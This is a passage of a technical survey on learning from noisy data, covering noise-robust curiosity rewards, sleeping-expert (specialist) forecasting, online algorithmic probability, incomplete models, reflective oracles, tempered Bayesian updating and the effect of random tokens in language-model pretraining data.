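Hou and colleagues approximate information gain by how much a neural network's predictions improve. A second network estimates the average error that the previous version of the first network would make after a given observation and action. The agent's reward is this estimate minus the current version's error. Once the first network has finished modelling a source of noise, the average reward from that source is zero.

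Assuming Gaussian noise and an approximate formula for the likelihood, they prove that the reward is at least a constant times the information gain, and that each is zero when the other is. They call the reward a monotone indicator of information gain, but the stated theorem includes only these two results, so a large reward need not mean that the agent has gained much information.

Hou and colleagues tested the method in a car-control task with an extra action that freezes the car and replaces its true position and speed with random numbers. They compared how much of the space of positions and speeds different agents explored with and without this action.

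| Source of the reward | Explored without noise | Explored with noise |
|---|---|---|
| improvement in predictions | 77% | 67% |
| disagreement among several networks | 91% | 61% |
| prediction error in learned features | 91% | 13% |

Rewarding improvement reduced the damage from noise but led to less exploration when there was no noise. Its lead over rewarding disagreement in the noisy version is uncertain, because its results over five runs had a standard deviation of nearly 15 percentage points.

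Disagreement among separately trained networks works as a reward because noise affects them all in the same way. After training on enough static, they all predict roughly the average picture, so they agree even though each still makes large errors. At first they may disagree about the noise too, which could explain why this agent explored a third less in the noisy version.

Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, address another weakness of disagreement. When an agent plans 15 steps ahead, it may expect the networks to disagree at every step about the same unexplored junction in a maze. Adding up the disagreements would count one unknown 15 times, much as long repetitions made one lucky guess count as many successes in Garrabrant's second counterexample. Joseph and colleagues subtract the part of each step's disagreement that earlier steps in the plan already account for. They also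 add an estimate of the noise to the disagreement before taking a logarithm, so that disagreements much smaller than the noise hardly affect the reward.

On three puzzle tasks with a noisy television, the agents that did not use disagreement almost never succeeded, while the two agents rewarded for disagreement, one with a correction for repeated disagreement and one without, kept solving the puzzles throughout training. The correction helped most on one of the tasks without noise, where it led to about ten times as many successes as plain disagreement. On another task without noise, an agent rewarded for reaching a wide variety of states succeeded about twice as often as the agent with the corrected reward.

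## Predicting only where a rule applies

AIXI's mixture never predicts the agent's actions, so a hypothesis cannot lose weight by modelling them badly. A learner can treat other noise the same way if it uses each rule only at the positions the rule covers. There are several ways to do this, and the simplest runs on an ordinary computer.

### Specialists

Before each bit, a specialist looks at the past and either gives probabilities or abstains, in which case it is asleep. Chernov and Vovk (2009), in *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice*, describe an algorithm that combines specialists under many kinds of loss, and they credit Yoav Freund and colleagues with the version for log loss. Specialist i starts with a positive weight wᵢ, and the weights sum to one. If it gives bit b the probability pᵢ(b), the learner predicts

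p(b) = Σ wᵢ · pᵢ(b) / Σ wᵢ,

where both sums run over the awake specialists only. When b arrives, the learner multiplies the weight of each awake specialist by pᵢ(b) / p(b) and leaves the weights of the sleeping ones unchanged.

The new weights of the awake specialists have the same sum as their old ones, so the update only moves weight among them. The total stays at one, and no specialist can ever have a weight above one. But a specialist's weight doubles for each bit by which its log loss, over the positions where it is awake, falls below the learner's. Hence

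learner's log loss while i is awake ≤ i's log loss while awake + log₂(1/wᵢ),

where wᵢ is the initial weight. This holds on every sequence and for all the specialists at once. The bits during which a specialist sleeps do not appear on either side.

The copying rule described earlier lost to a fair coin in dense noise because its weight also depended on a bad model of the noise. As a specialist, the rule is awake only at the copied bits, and it predicts each of them with certainty. Suppose it starts with a weight of 0.01, and the other 0.99 goes to a coin specialist that is always awake and always predicts 1/2. On a noise bit, only the coin specialist is awake, so the learner also predicts 1/2 and no weight changes. Each copied bit doubles the copying specialist's weight relative to the coin specialist's. The ratio therefore rises from 1 to 99 at the start to 128 to 99 after seven copied bits,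 however many noise bits lie between them.

| Copied bits seen | Copying specialist's weight | Probability given to the next correct copied bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.505 |
| 3 | 0.075 | 0.537 |
| 7 | 0.564 | 0.782 |
| 10 | 0.912 | 0.956 |
| 14 | 0.994 | 0.997 |

Over the infinite sequence, the learner's total log loss on the copied bits is at most log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits. Each wrong guess adds at least one bit of loss, so the learner makes at most six wrong guesses there.

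Specialists also solve the problem with hypotheses E and O, whose mixture gave each correct even bit a probability of only 2/3 on a sequence of 0s. If we replace E with a specialist that predicts 0 at even positions and makes no prediction at odd ones, replace O with one that predicts 0 only at odd positions, and add a coin specialist, all with equal weights, the learner's total loss on the even bits is at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits. Its forecasts of those bits therefore approach certainty.

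### Why the corrected copy exists here

*MetaCURL* (2024), a reinforcement learning paper, uses a general substitution that explains why this works. We can treat a sleeping specialist as if it predicted whatever the learner predicts. The specialist then follows its own rule where it is awake and matches the learner everywhere else.

The definition looks circular, because the learner's forecast now depends on specialists that repeat the learner's forecast. The circle is easy to solve. If the sleeping specialists have total weight s, the forecast must satisfy

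p(b) = Σ wᵢ · pᵢ(b) + s · p(b),

with the sum over the awake specialists. Since their weights add up to 1 − s, solving for p(b) gives the formula above. The specialist algorithm is therefore an ordinary Bayesian mixture that contains its own corrected copies, and the regret bound is ordinary dominance. M's class has no room for such copies, but a finite list of specialists creates them with a single division.

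*Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part II* (2025) uses the substitution to combine temperature forecasts when only some of them are awake. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) points out that sleeping experts can also represent a list of experts that grows over time. Someone who thinks of a new rule after a million bits can add it as a specialist that has slept until then, provided that some of the initial weight was held in reserve.

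### Imperfect rules and other kinds of loss

A specialist can give probabilities other than 0 and 1. Suppose that each even bit repeats its predecessor with probability 0.9, no matter how an adversary chooses the odd bits, and that a specialist with weight 0.01 gives exactly this probability. No predictor has a lower expected log loss at the even positions than this specialist, so the argument from Solomonoff's proof applies to those positions alone. The expected sum of the learner's squared errors there is at most ½ ln 100 ≈ 2.3. Nobody has proved such convergence for the normalised predictor, but the proof takes only a few lines for any rule already on a list of specialists.

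Chernov and Vovk derive specialists as a special case of a wider setting, in which each expert has its own loss function for scoring the learner. A sleeping expert's loss function is temporarily zero for every forecast. For squared error, their bound has ½ ln(1/wᵢ) in place of log₂(1/wᵢ), and the learner combines the forecasts by a slightly different formula.

No such bound exists for a learner that must guess 0 or 1. In the online discussion *Hutter's decision-theoretic argument for Solomonoff induction*, Ebtekar (2022) asked whether acting on the universal mixture could nearly match every computable rival on arbitrary sequences, whatever the loss. Tor Lattimore replied with a counterexample. For any deterministic guesser, some sequence makes every guess wrong, so the guesser makes T errors in T rounds, while either "always 0" or "always 1" makes at most T/2 errors on the same sequence.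 Ebtekar later noted that the mixture's probabilities should converge to 1/2 on such a sequence, so the forecasts are reasonable even though every guess based on them is wrong. In the same discussion, Hutter advised randomising the guesses. A specialist whose rule never errs avoids the problem, because the bound on log loss also bounds the number of wrong guesses.

### What specialists require

Someone has to write the list of specialists, and each specialist must compute in finite time, before the bit arrives, whether it is awake. By an extension of Putnam's argument, any computable list of such specialists omits some rules that always finish. The learner must also run every specialist at each position and combine the forecasts of those that are awake. With a million candidate film classifiers, the bits of the films never affect the weights, but the learner has to run a million programs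 on every film.

A specialist's guarantee covers the total loss over all the positions where it is awake, so higher losses at some of those positions can still be offset by lower losses at others. In an example that does not come from a published source, a noise bit, which is a fair coin flip, comes before each copied bit. The specialists are the copying specialist, the coin specialist, and a third that wakes only at the noise bits and assigns probability 0.9 to a 1.

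- At each copied bit, once the copying specialist dominates, the coin specialist's weight halves while the biased specialist sleeps.
- At each noise bit, the coin specialist gains an average of 0.737 bits on the biased one.

The coin specialist falls behind the biased one by about 0.26 bits per pair on average. Eventually the learner predicts the copied bits almost perfectly but assigns probability 0.9 to a 1 on fair coin flips. This breaks no guarantee, because the learner loses about 1.74 bits per pair and the coin specialist loses two. The coin specialist gave the correct probabilities for the coin flips but lost its influence there because it also predicted the copied bits. Splitting it into two coin specialists, one for each kind of position, solves the problem. A forecaster should therefore predict only where its predictions are useful, and whoever writes the list of forecasters has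 to know where that is.

### Online algorithmic probability

In 2008, Alexey Chernov, Alexander Shen, Nikolay Vereshchagin and Vladimir Vovk defined online algorithmic probability, a version of M that reads the inputs instead of predicting them. For classification, it includes every computable classifier without listing them. Bauwens and Kuznetsov describe it in an appendix and compare it with M.

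An online semimeasure P assigns a number to each history of inputs and labels. If h is a history that ends with a label and x is the next input, then

P(h, x) = P(h) and P(h, x) ≥ P(h, x, 0) + P(h, x, 1).

The equation means that the value stays the same after any input and can fall only after a label. As with ordinary semimeasures, among the online semimeasures that a program can approximate from below, there is one, M_on, that is at least a constant times every other. AIXI's mixture is an example, with actions as the inputs and percepts as the labels.

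Suppose that a self-delimiting program of k bits computes the correct classifier. In natural logarithms, the total log loss on the labels is a sum of terms such as

ln (M_on(h, x) / M_on(h, x, correct label)).

Since the next input leaves the value unchanged, each denominator equals the next numerator. Everything cancels except the first numerator, which is at most one, and the last denominator, which never falls below a constant times 2⁻ᵏ. The error on a label is at most its log loss, so the errors satisfy

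Σ error ≤ k ln 2 + constant

for any sequence of inputs. For a 1,000-bit film classifier, the main term is about 693, however long and complicated the films are. The bound needs no normalisation. It already counts any probability that M_on assigns to neither label.

Bauwens and Kuznetsov had shown that the normalised predictor's total error can grow without limit on the same task, even when every label is 0. The error on a label depends on the weight of the programs that go wrong there relative to the weight of those that remain. Under M_on, the correct classifier reads the inputs, so it keeps the remaining weight above a constant times 2⁻ᵏ. Under M, a program has to print the inputs as well as the labels, so the remaining weight shrinks with every input bit that M cannot predict. Wrong programs with a tiny combined weight can then still cause a noticeable error.

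M_on can also learn labels with random mistakes. If a computable rule gives the probability of each label from the past and the current input, Hutter's argument for conditional hypotheses bounds the expected total squared error for every choice of inputs.

The learner has to know in advance which symbols are inputs. This is natural for films and their labels, but general patterns have no single division into inputs and labels. M_on also does not predict the inputs, and a hypothesis gains no weight by explaining them. A program in its class can still draw conclusions from the inputs when it predicts a label, but describing how takes extra bits.

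Bauwens and Kuznetsov note that, in the online setting, the description length of a whole sequence is not always the sum of the description length of its labels given the inputs and that of its inputs given the labels, although this holds approximately for programs with limited memory. The forecasts of M_on are also no easier to compute than M's.

### Incomplete models

A specialist must give definite probabilities whenever it is awake, but some knowledge is too weak to determine them. For example, one may know only that the next number will be odd, or that an event has a probability of at least 0.1. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) represents such knowledge as the set of all probability distributions over infinite sequences that are compatible with it, without ranking them by likelihood.

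For repeated bits, the set contains every distribution under which each even bit is certain to repeat the bit before it. One member makes the odd bits fair coin flips, another makes them all 0, and others are not computable. Kosoy also gives an example with a faulty sensor that reports 0, 1 or 2. At each step, with probability 0.3, the sensor reports one of the three numbers with equal probability, regardless of the true value. Each number therefore has a probability of at least 0.1 at every step, whatever the underlying process does. The incomplete model is the set of all distributions with this property.

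The sets must be convex, meaning that any average of two distributions in a set is also in the set. The distributions that respect the copying rule form a convex set, because averaging two of them gives another that respects it. The distributions that make the next bit certain, whether 0 or 1, do not form a convex set, because the average of "certainly 0" and "certainly 1" is a fair coin flip, which leaves the bit uncertain.

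When there are finitely many possible observations, one updates an incomplete model by taking each member that gave the history a positive probability, conditioning it on that history, and adding any limits of the resulting distributions. The members have no weights to change, unlike those of a Bayesian mixture. A member that predicted the noise badly therefore stays in the set as long as it gave the history a positive probability, so no amount of noise can weaken the copying rule. For the same reason, the model never learns anything about the noise, and a separate model has to supply that knowledge. For more general observations, Kosoy allows an updated set that is larger than necessary, as long as it is convex, varies with the history in a suitably regular way, and includes the required conditional distributions. If one updates to the set of all distributions, the guarantee still holds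 but is trivial.

Even an exact update can make a model less informative. One example is the set of all distributions over two bits in which each bit, taken alone, is a fair coin flip. Before either bit arrives, every distribution in the set gives the second bit a probability of 1/2 of being 1. But the set allows the bits to be always equal or always different, so once the first bit has arrived, the second can have any probability from 0 to 1 of being 1.

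### The guarantee and the gamblers behind it

Kosoy proved that for any countable collection of incomplete models, there is a single forecaster whose forecasts converge, with probability 1, to every model in the collection that contains the true distribution. The true distribution need not be computable, and an adversary may choose it in response to the forecasts. Since there are only countably many programs, one collection can include every rule that a program computes for selected bits.

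The forecasts concern the entire future, so the theorem requires a measure of distance from a forecast to a set. Kosoy uses the Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric, also called the earth mover's distance, and rescales it as time passes. In the repeated-bits example, differences further in the future count for less. As a result, for any fixed number of steps ahead, the forecaster's probability that the pair at that distance will match tends to 1. Unlike Bayesian convergence when the true distribution is in the class, the guarantee does not make the forecast reliable over the whole infinite future at once. Kosoy also gives no rate of convergence, so the theorem does not limit how many bad forecasts come first.

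The proof adapts the market from logical induction, in which gamblers bet at the odds implied by the forecasts. Suppose the forecaster gives a probability of 0.7 that the next even bit will repeat the bit before it. One gambler then pays 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it does. The copying rule guarantees that it does, so the gambler gains 30 cents each time. The forecaster chooses its forecasts so that the gamblers never make a net profit as a group. Because each gambler has a limited budget, no single one can make unlimited profits, so such mistakes must die out.

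If a forecast lies outside a closed convex set of distributions, a standard theorem of geometry guarantees a bet with positive expected profit under every distribution in the set. Without convexity, there may be no such bet. For example, suppose the next bit is certain but unknown, and the forecast is 1/2. A bet on 1 loses if the bit is certainly 0, and a bet on 0 loses if it is certainly 1, so no bet is profitable in both cases.

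Kosoy points out that models such as the repeated-bits one are specialists if only the next observation matters. The model of odd numbers, by contrast, applies at every position, but it determines only that the observation is odd and leaves the probabilities of the individual odd numbers open.

Kosoy's result has this generality, but it proves only that the forecaster exists. The proof uses a fixed-point theorem, which ensures that suitable odds exist without showing how to find them, and the paper does not analyse how much computation the forecaster would need. For single bits, Chernov and Vovk's related method of defensive forecasting is practical. The learner repeatedly halves an interval of probabilities to find the one at which the gamblers as a group gain equally little from either outcome.

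### Reflective oracles

Kusum's predictor learns incomplete models with a bound on its errors. It queries a reflective oracle about programs that may themselves query the oracle. Each query tests whether program T, given a particular history, outputs a 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller. If the two are equal, it may answer at random.

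The oracle's random answers prevent the contradiction behind Putnam's argument. A program can query the oracle on whether its own probability of outputting a 1 is above 1/2, then output a 0 if the answer is yes and a 1 if it is no. If the probability were above 1/2, the oracle would return yes and the program would always output a 0. If it were below 1/2, the program would always output a 1. Both cases are contradictory, so the probability must be exactly 1/2. The oracle can then return yes half the time, which makes the program output a 1 half the time, as required.

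The oracle also removes the missing mass. Suppose a program outputs a 1 with probability 0.3 and a 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle divides the remaining 0.2 between the two outputs, so a 1 has some definite probability between 0.3 and 0.5 and a 0 has the rest. Every program with access to the oracle therefore defines a proper probability measure. The optimal predictor for all of these measures is itself a program with access to the oracle, so it belongs to the class it predicts. That class also contains any modified version of the predictor that a program can compute from its forecasts, including the corrected copy that M's class lacks.

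When a forecast lies outside the limits that one of Kusum's rules places on the probability of a 1, the corrected copy moves it to the nearest limit. If the limits are 0.6 and 0.9, for example, it changes a forecast of 0.4 to 0.6. This lowers the expected log loss whenever the true probability lies within the limits. In this example, it reduces the loss by at least 2 × (0.6 − 0.4)² = 0.08, using natural logarithms. If the true probability is 0.7, the reduction is about 0.16.

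By dominance, the copy can save at most a fixed amount over the whole sequence, so the predictor cannot stay outside the limits for long. If a program of k bits computes them, the expected number of forecasts that miss them by more than ε is at most

(k ln 2 + constant) / (2ε²).

For k = 100 and ε = 0.1, the main term is about 3,470. Kosoy's theorem covers many more kinds of incomplete model but gives no such number.

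### Longer forecasts and calibration

Kusum extends the bound to events that involve the next m bits, such as "at least three of the next ten bits will be 1s". Forecasts of such events overlap, so she divides the positions into m series in which they do not, and builds a corrected copy for each series. The bound on the expected total squared error becomes

(m/2) × (k + log₂ m + constant) × ln 2,

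with log₂ m rounded up. Here k is the length of a program that specifies m, the events and the limits on their probabilities. For k = 100 and m = 10, the main term is about 360, compared with 35 for the next bit alone.

The reflective predictor also gives calibrated forecasts on every sequence, including at positions where no rule applies. For instance, if it keeps giving probabilities between 0.6 and 0.7 that the next bit is a 1, the proportion of 1s among those bits eventually lies in or arbitrarily close to that range. To avoid a sharp cut-off, Kusum gives less weight to forecasts near the ends of the range. The proof uses another modified copy of the predictor, which shifts the forecasts slightly in one direction. If the predictor's forecasts were persistently too low or too high, one of these shifted copies would gain on it without limit, which would contradict dominance. The mixture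 of E and O is not calibrated in this sense on a sequence of 0s.

In 2023, Ebtekar asked whether the sum of the probabilities that Solomonoff's predictor M assigns to a 1 always stays close to the actual number of 1s. He suspected that M might fail by predicting the 0s almost perfectly while its predictions of the 1s stayed uncertain, though he doubted that this could happen. Kusum proves that the reflective predictor's average difference between forecast and outcome tends to zero on every sequence. Her proof requires the shifted copies to be in the class, so it does not apply to M.

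She also constructs a reflective predictor whose forecasts are enough to compute every other hypothesis in the class. She stores the hypotheses' probabilities in the forecasts that come after certain strings, each some number of 1s followed by a single 0. A probability p, for example, becomes a forecast of 1/3 + p/3. No sequence begins with more than one of these strings, so storing the probabilities changes at most one forecast on any sequence, and the altered predictor gives every sequence at least a third of the probability that the original did. A hypothesis's description length then differs by at most a constant between programs that use the oracle and programs that read the predictor's forecasts.

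The user of such a predictor does not have to list the rules or fix in advance which positions are inputs. But the theorem covers only rules whose program returns its limits after every possible history, so it excludes rules that abstain by running forever. No one can build the predictor as described, either. At best, a program can approach the answers of some reflective oracles through successive guesses, as it can approach M's forecasts.

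## Limiting the influence of noisy observations

Specialists keep noise from changing a rule's weight, but they require knowing where each rule applies. A learner without that information must learn from all its data, though it can limit how much each observation changes its weights.

### Tempered updating

Ordinary Bayesian updating multiplies a hypothesis's weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to each new bit. Tempered updating first raises this probability to a power τ, usually between 0 and 1:

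new weight of ν ∝ old weight of ν × ν(b | past)^τ.

The learner then rescales the weights so that they sum to one. A power of 1 gives ordinary updating, and a power of 0 leaves the weights unchanged. When the power τ is between 0 and 1, a hypothesis whose log loss is one bit lower than another's gains weight relative to it by a factor of 2^τ instead of 2.

Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, reviews a justification for tempering that does not require any hypothesis to be true. The tempered weights minimise τ times the average log loss of the hypotheses plus a penalty for moving away from the initial weights. A smaller τ gives the data less influence relative to that penalty.

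Tempering affects only hypotheses that assign probabilities other than 0 and 1, because 0 and 1 stay the same when raised to any positive power. It would therefore change nothing in the coin-flip version of M, where every program prints one definite sequence.

Peter Grünwald proposed tempering as a remedy for cases in which every hypothesis is wrong. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, demonstrate the problem with curve fitting. Each point is generated by flipping a fair coin. On heads, the horizontal position is random and the height is 0 plus Gaussian noise, and on tails, the point lies exactly at (0, 0). The learner averages over polynomials of degree 0 to 50 and wrongly assumes that the noise has the same variance everywhere. The correct curve, the flat line at height 0, is among its hypotheses.

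After 100 points, ordinary updating favoured curves with many bends, which predicted new heights badly. It predicted very well when it used only the noisy points, so the harm came from the other points, about 50 of them, which lie exactly on the correct line. In related experiments with more data, ordinary updating shifted weight to ever more complicated hypotheses. Grünwald and van Ommen call this inconsistency but acknowledge that finite experiments cannot prove it.

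This happens because a mixture of bad hypotheses can have a lower log loss than the best single one. The noise is zero at the centre and large elsewhere, and no hypothesis in the class allows for that. But averaging over many bent curves gives a narrow forecast at the centre and wide ones elsewhere. This matches the noise better than the flat line does, so the weights stay on the bent curves.

A low enough power prevents this. Let ν* be the hypothesis with the lowest expected log loss. Grünwald and van Ommen require that, for every hypothesis ν,

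average of (ν(outcome) / ν*(outcome))^τ ≤ 1,

where the average is over outcomes from the true source. Suppose, for example, that a fair coin generates the data and the only hypotheses are coins that give a 1 with probability 0.25 or 0.8. The first is better, with an average loss of 1.21 bits against 1.32. With τ = 1, the average ratio is ½(0.8/0.25) + ½(0.2/0.75) ≈ 1.73. The worse coin's relative weight shrinks in a typical run, but in a few lucky runs it grows so much that the average rises. With only two hypotheses this does little harm, but in a large class some wrong hypothesis may be having a lucky run at any time. The condition holds here for powers up to about 0.10.

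When the condition holds, tempered updating is equivalent to ordinary updating with a different set of hypotheses. Each new hypothesis gives an outcome its true probability times the τ-th power of the ratio above. For ν* the ratio is always 1, so the hypothesis that replaces it is the true distribution, and the usual convergence theorems apply. Learning is slower by a factor of roughly 1/τ.

Tempering is for learners that need the best single hypothesis or good predictions under some measure other than log loss. In the first version of the same paper, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) say that ordinary updating is fine for anyone who cares only about log loss. In their *Supplementary material*, they add that wrong models cause some problems that tempering cannot solve.

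### Choosing the power

The right power depends on the unknown source, so the learner has to estimate that power. Grünwald's SafeBayes algorithm tries a list of powers, such as 1, 1/2 and 1/4. For each power, it goes through the data in order and computes the tempered weights from the earlier observations. It then uses those weights to average the individual hypotheses' log losses on the next observation. It chooses the power with the lowest total of these average losses.

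SafeBayes scores the average log loss of a hypothesis drawn at random according to the weights, because the mixture's own forecasts can have a low log loss even when its weights are on bad hypotheses. For example, an equal mixture of the earlier two coins, which give a 1 with probability 1/4 and 3/4, loses 1 bit on a fair coin flip, while a coin drawn at random from the pair loses 1.21 bits on average. The coins' errors cancel out in the mixture's forecast but still count in SafeBayes's score. In the polynomial experiment, SafeBayes chose a power of about 0.4 and predicted well. Across their experiments, Grünwald and van Ommen found that it did much better than ordinary updating when the model was wrong and hardly worse when the model was right.

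Statisticians have proposed many other rules. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (Lee, Liu and Nicholls, 2025) notes that these rules serve different goals. Some are designed to produce intervals that contain the true value at the stated rate, and others to predict held-out data well.

A plausible rule for choosing the power can also fail to use the data. In *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?*, Le (2026) analysed a rule that simulates new data from the fitted model and picks the smallest power at which the real data do not look unusually improbable. For a standard regression with Gaussian noise of unknown variance and a common uninformative prior, Le proved that the result of this check depends only on the power, the number of observations and the number of coefficients, so the choice is fixed before any data arrive.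 In simulations with 80 observations, the rule always chose 0.1, the lowest power available. Intervals meant to contain 90 per cent of new observations contained 97 to 99 per cent and were 1.5 to 1.9 times as wide as those from held-out selection. The exact result does not hold with an informative prior, but Le warns that this does not make the rule reliable.

The choice of power often matters little for prediction. In *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) proved that the effect of the power on forecasts vanishes as data accumulate, even when the model is wrong, provided that the weights concentrate around one hypothesis. The power matters in the polynomial experiment because the weights fail to concentrate on the best hypothesis. It can also matter in small samples, and McLatchie and colleagues still found some differences with 100 coin flips.

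### One power for good and bad bits

Using a single power for all bits reduces the influence of informative bits and noise by the same factor. The earlier example of copied bits among fair coin flips shows the drawback. Hypothesis A includes the copying rule but gives each noise bit a probability of 0.9 of being a 1, B models every bit as a fair flip, and C includes both the copying rule and the correct noise probabilities. In the next table, there are two noise bits per copied bit. A and B start with equal weights, and C starts with a millionth of B's weight.

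| Power | B's average lead over A after 100 copied bits | Copied bits before C overtakes B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 bits | 21 |
| 0.5 | 24 bits | 41 |
| 0.1 | 4.9 bits | 203 |

A low power delays the point at which B overtakes A but doesn't prevent it, because B still has the lower total loss. Meanwhile, C needs almost ten times as many copied bits, even though nothing is wrong with it.

Tempering does not fix the mixture of E and O either. On a sequence of 0s, that mixture gives each correct even bit a probability of 2/3. With a power of 0.5 this rises to 0.71, but it stays below 3/4 even with a power close to 0.

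A learner could avoid these problems by using a power of 0 on the noise and 1 on the copied bits, but it would have to know which bits are which. Jewson describes a similar limitation in statistical models with several unknown quantities, where one power cannot in general correct the uncertainty about all of them.

### Splitting data into a model and a remainder

A learner can try to separate the regular part of the data from the random part, instead of discounting every bit equally. A two-part description of a string x first specifies a model, which is a finite set S of strings that includes x, and then identifies x within S. The second part takes log₂|S| bits, where |S| is the number of strings in S. It treats these strings as equally likely, so any detail of x that the model doesn't specify counts as noise.

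The Kolmogorov structure function records the best split for each size of model:

h(k) = the smallest log₂|S| among sets S that contain x and have K(S) ≤ k.

In a string of 1,000 bit pairs, the first bit of each pair is a coin flip and the second copies it. We assume that specifying the string's length takes 20 bits and stating the copying rule takes another 20.

| Model | Bits for the model | Bits for the remainder | Total |
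|---|---|---|---|
| all strings of 2,000 bits | 20 | 2,000 | 2,020 |
| all such strings of repeated pairs | 40 | 1,000 | 1,040 |
| pairs, with the first 500 flips specified | 540 | 500 | 1,040 |
| this string alone | 1,040 | 0 | 1,040 |

The structure function stays at 2,000 until k reaches 40, where it drops to 1,000. After that, each additional bit of model removes one bit from the remainder, so a larger model only adds copied noise. The copying rule is the smallest model with the lowest total of model and remainder bits. In *Understanding the Behaviors of LLMs*, Jian Li describes such a model as capturing all the structure in the string and leaving the randomness to the remainder. He also points out that K is incomputable, so no program can calculate the whole curve.

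A finite two-part description can handle a rule with random exceptions. If a 100-bit rule gets 900 of 1,000 labels right, identifying the 100 exceptions takes about 470 bits. The total of about 570 bits is well below the 1,000 needed without a rule. At this error rate, using the rule shortens the description once there are more than about 200 labels.

The split helps less when the unwanted part of the data is regular. Suppose the 100 wrong labels all come from a labeller who marks sepia films as colour, and that this habit can be described in 60 bits. Including the habit in the model shortens the description by about 410 bits, so the best description reproduces the labeller's mistakes. The learner could make each bit of model count ten times as much as a bit of remainder, as a power of 0.1 does when the learner picks a single hypothesis. The habit would then count as 600 bits, more than the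 470 needed to list the mistakes, so the best description would leave it out. But with 2,000 labels and the same error rate, listing the mistakes would take about 940 bits, and the best description would include the habit again.

Steeper penalties have another weakness when the hypotheses are general programs. In the comments on the online post *More and Less than Solomonoff Induction*, one participant suggests reducing the weights of long programs faster than usual, so that short descriptions of a distribution outweigh programs that store the noise. Another replies that the winning program might itself run an approximate form of Solomonoff induction. Such a program is short, and the steeper penalty would not apply to the hypotheses inside it.

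### Specifying the noise in advance

The post itself proposes a more direct way to separate wanted from unwanted data. A learner with limited computing time cannot find a program that reproduces a large body of data exactly, and should not have to if much of it is irrelevant. It should instead look for a hypothesis about the part of interest and combine it with a fixed noise distribution that describes the rest. The weight of a hypothesis is then proportional to

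initial weight × probability of the data, given the hypothesis and the noise distribution.

Participants in the discussion object that this adds little, because Solomonoff's mixture already covers lawful noise and most machine-learning methods assume some form of noise. One participant agrees, however, that a learner with limited resources has a problem the ideal predictor doesn't, because any resources the learner uses on irrelevant properties of the data are unavailable for the relevant ones.

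The greater difficulty is that someone has to supply the noise distribution, and an error in it can affect which rule the learner finds. In the polynomial experiment, the class contained the correct curve and only the assumption about the noise was wrong. The following calculation, which does not come from a published source, shows the same effect for labels. A learner weighs a correct rule against the hypothesis that labels are fair coin flips, and a random 20 per cent of the labels are wrong. The rule's prior weight is a millionth of that of the coin-flip hypothesis.

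| Assumed share of wrong labels | Rule's average gain per label | Labels needed to overtake the coin |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.34 bits | never |
| 5% | 0.08 bits | about 260 |
| 20% (correct) | 0.28 bits | about 72 |
| 40% | 0.15 bits | about 137 |

Overestimating the noise only slows the learner down, but underestimating it can make the learner reject a correct rule. If the assumed error rate is 1 per cent, each wrong label lowers the rule's log-likelihood by 5.6 bits relative to that of a fair coin, while each correct label raises it by less than one bit.

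A learner can reduce this risk by mixing over many possible error rates, which adds about ½ log₂ n bits to its total log loss over n labels. This works if the errors are independent of one another and of the inputs. For measurements, Jewson describes the common practice of replacing Gaussian noise with a distribution that gives extreme values more probability. Under a Gaussian distribution, the log loss for an observation ten standard deviations from its predicted value is 72 bits higher than for one that matches the prediction, so a single faulty reading can outweigh hundreds of good ones. But Jewson also cites work on regression in which outliers still affected the fit under Student's t-distribution, a standard heavy-tailed replacement.

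### Noise in training data

Developers of language models usually try to remove noise before training. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, tested how much this matters for random tokens, such as the gibberish a web crawler collects when it decodes a page wrongly. They trained networks with the architecture and size of GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters, on eight billion tokens of web text plus various amounts of noise, then measured the loss on clean text and the accuracy of linear classifiers that used the networks' internal features.

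| Noise in the training data | Increase in loss on clean text | Average accuracy on four classification tasks |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 71.2% |
| 5% random tokens | 0.2% | 71.1% |
| 20% random tokens | about 1% | 71.3% |
| 5% tokens from a narrow part of the vocabulary | less than for 5% random tokens | 69.8% |

Filtering out the random tokens would therefore have gained very little. Ru and colleagues explain the small effect by assuming that noisy and clean passages never begin with the same tokens. The network can then detect noise from the preceding tokens, and its predictions for clean text need not change. Because this explanation relies on detectable noise in separate passages, the result does not extend to wrong labels or to random bits scattered among patterned ones.

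The training schedule may also have helped. If each batch contained 640 full-length sequences, the networks processed almost 200 billion tokens, or about 25 passes over the clean text when there was no noise. Losing a fifth of those passes to noise probably does less harm than losing a fifth of the text in a run that uses each document once.

The last row of the table shows that the effect of noise on loss can be a misleading measure of its harm. Ru and colleagues drew these token numbers from a narrow Gaussian distribution, which is easier to learn than uniform noise. The network's loss on clean text was lower than with uniform noise, but its features were less useful to linear classifiers. The drop disappeared with small neural-network classifiers, so the information may still have been present but harder for a linear classifier to use.

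Ru and colleagues also propose a remedy for networks already trained on noise. Their method perturbs the features while a classifier learns from them and penalises differences between the resulting gradients. With linear classifiers, it raised average accuracy by 0.7 percentage points for the network trained on clean data and by 0.2 points for the one trained on 20 per cent noise. It may be a useful training method, but these gains are not evidence that it repairs damage from random noise.

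A developer can instead keep every document and weight individual tokens by how learnable they are. One estimate of learnability is the current network's loss on a token minus the loss of a reference network trained on cleaner data. If both networks lose 13 bits on part of a random serial number, the difference is zero and the token gets little weight. If the current network loses 5 bits on a word in a proof and the reference network loses 1, the token gets a high weight. This method resembles Bhaskara and Wang's reward for prediction error above the expected noise, and it has the same weakness, because a pattern that the reference network has not learned produces the same zero difference as a random number.

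For wrong labels, the developer can also change the loss function. Suppose that 10 per cent of labels are wrong at random and a classifier gives probability p to the correct one. Its expected log loss is lowest at p = 0.9. If the loss is instead one minus the probability given to the observed label, the expected loss is

0.9(1 − p) + 0.1p = 0.9 − 0.8p,

which is lowest at p = 1. The classifier then learns the correct label with full confidence, but its forecasts no longer show how often the observed labels are wrong. Jewson reports a related proof from 2008 by Jiang and Tanner, who updated weights according to classification errors instead of log loss and obtained better predictions when the model was wrong.

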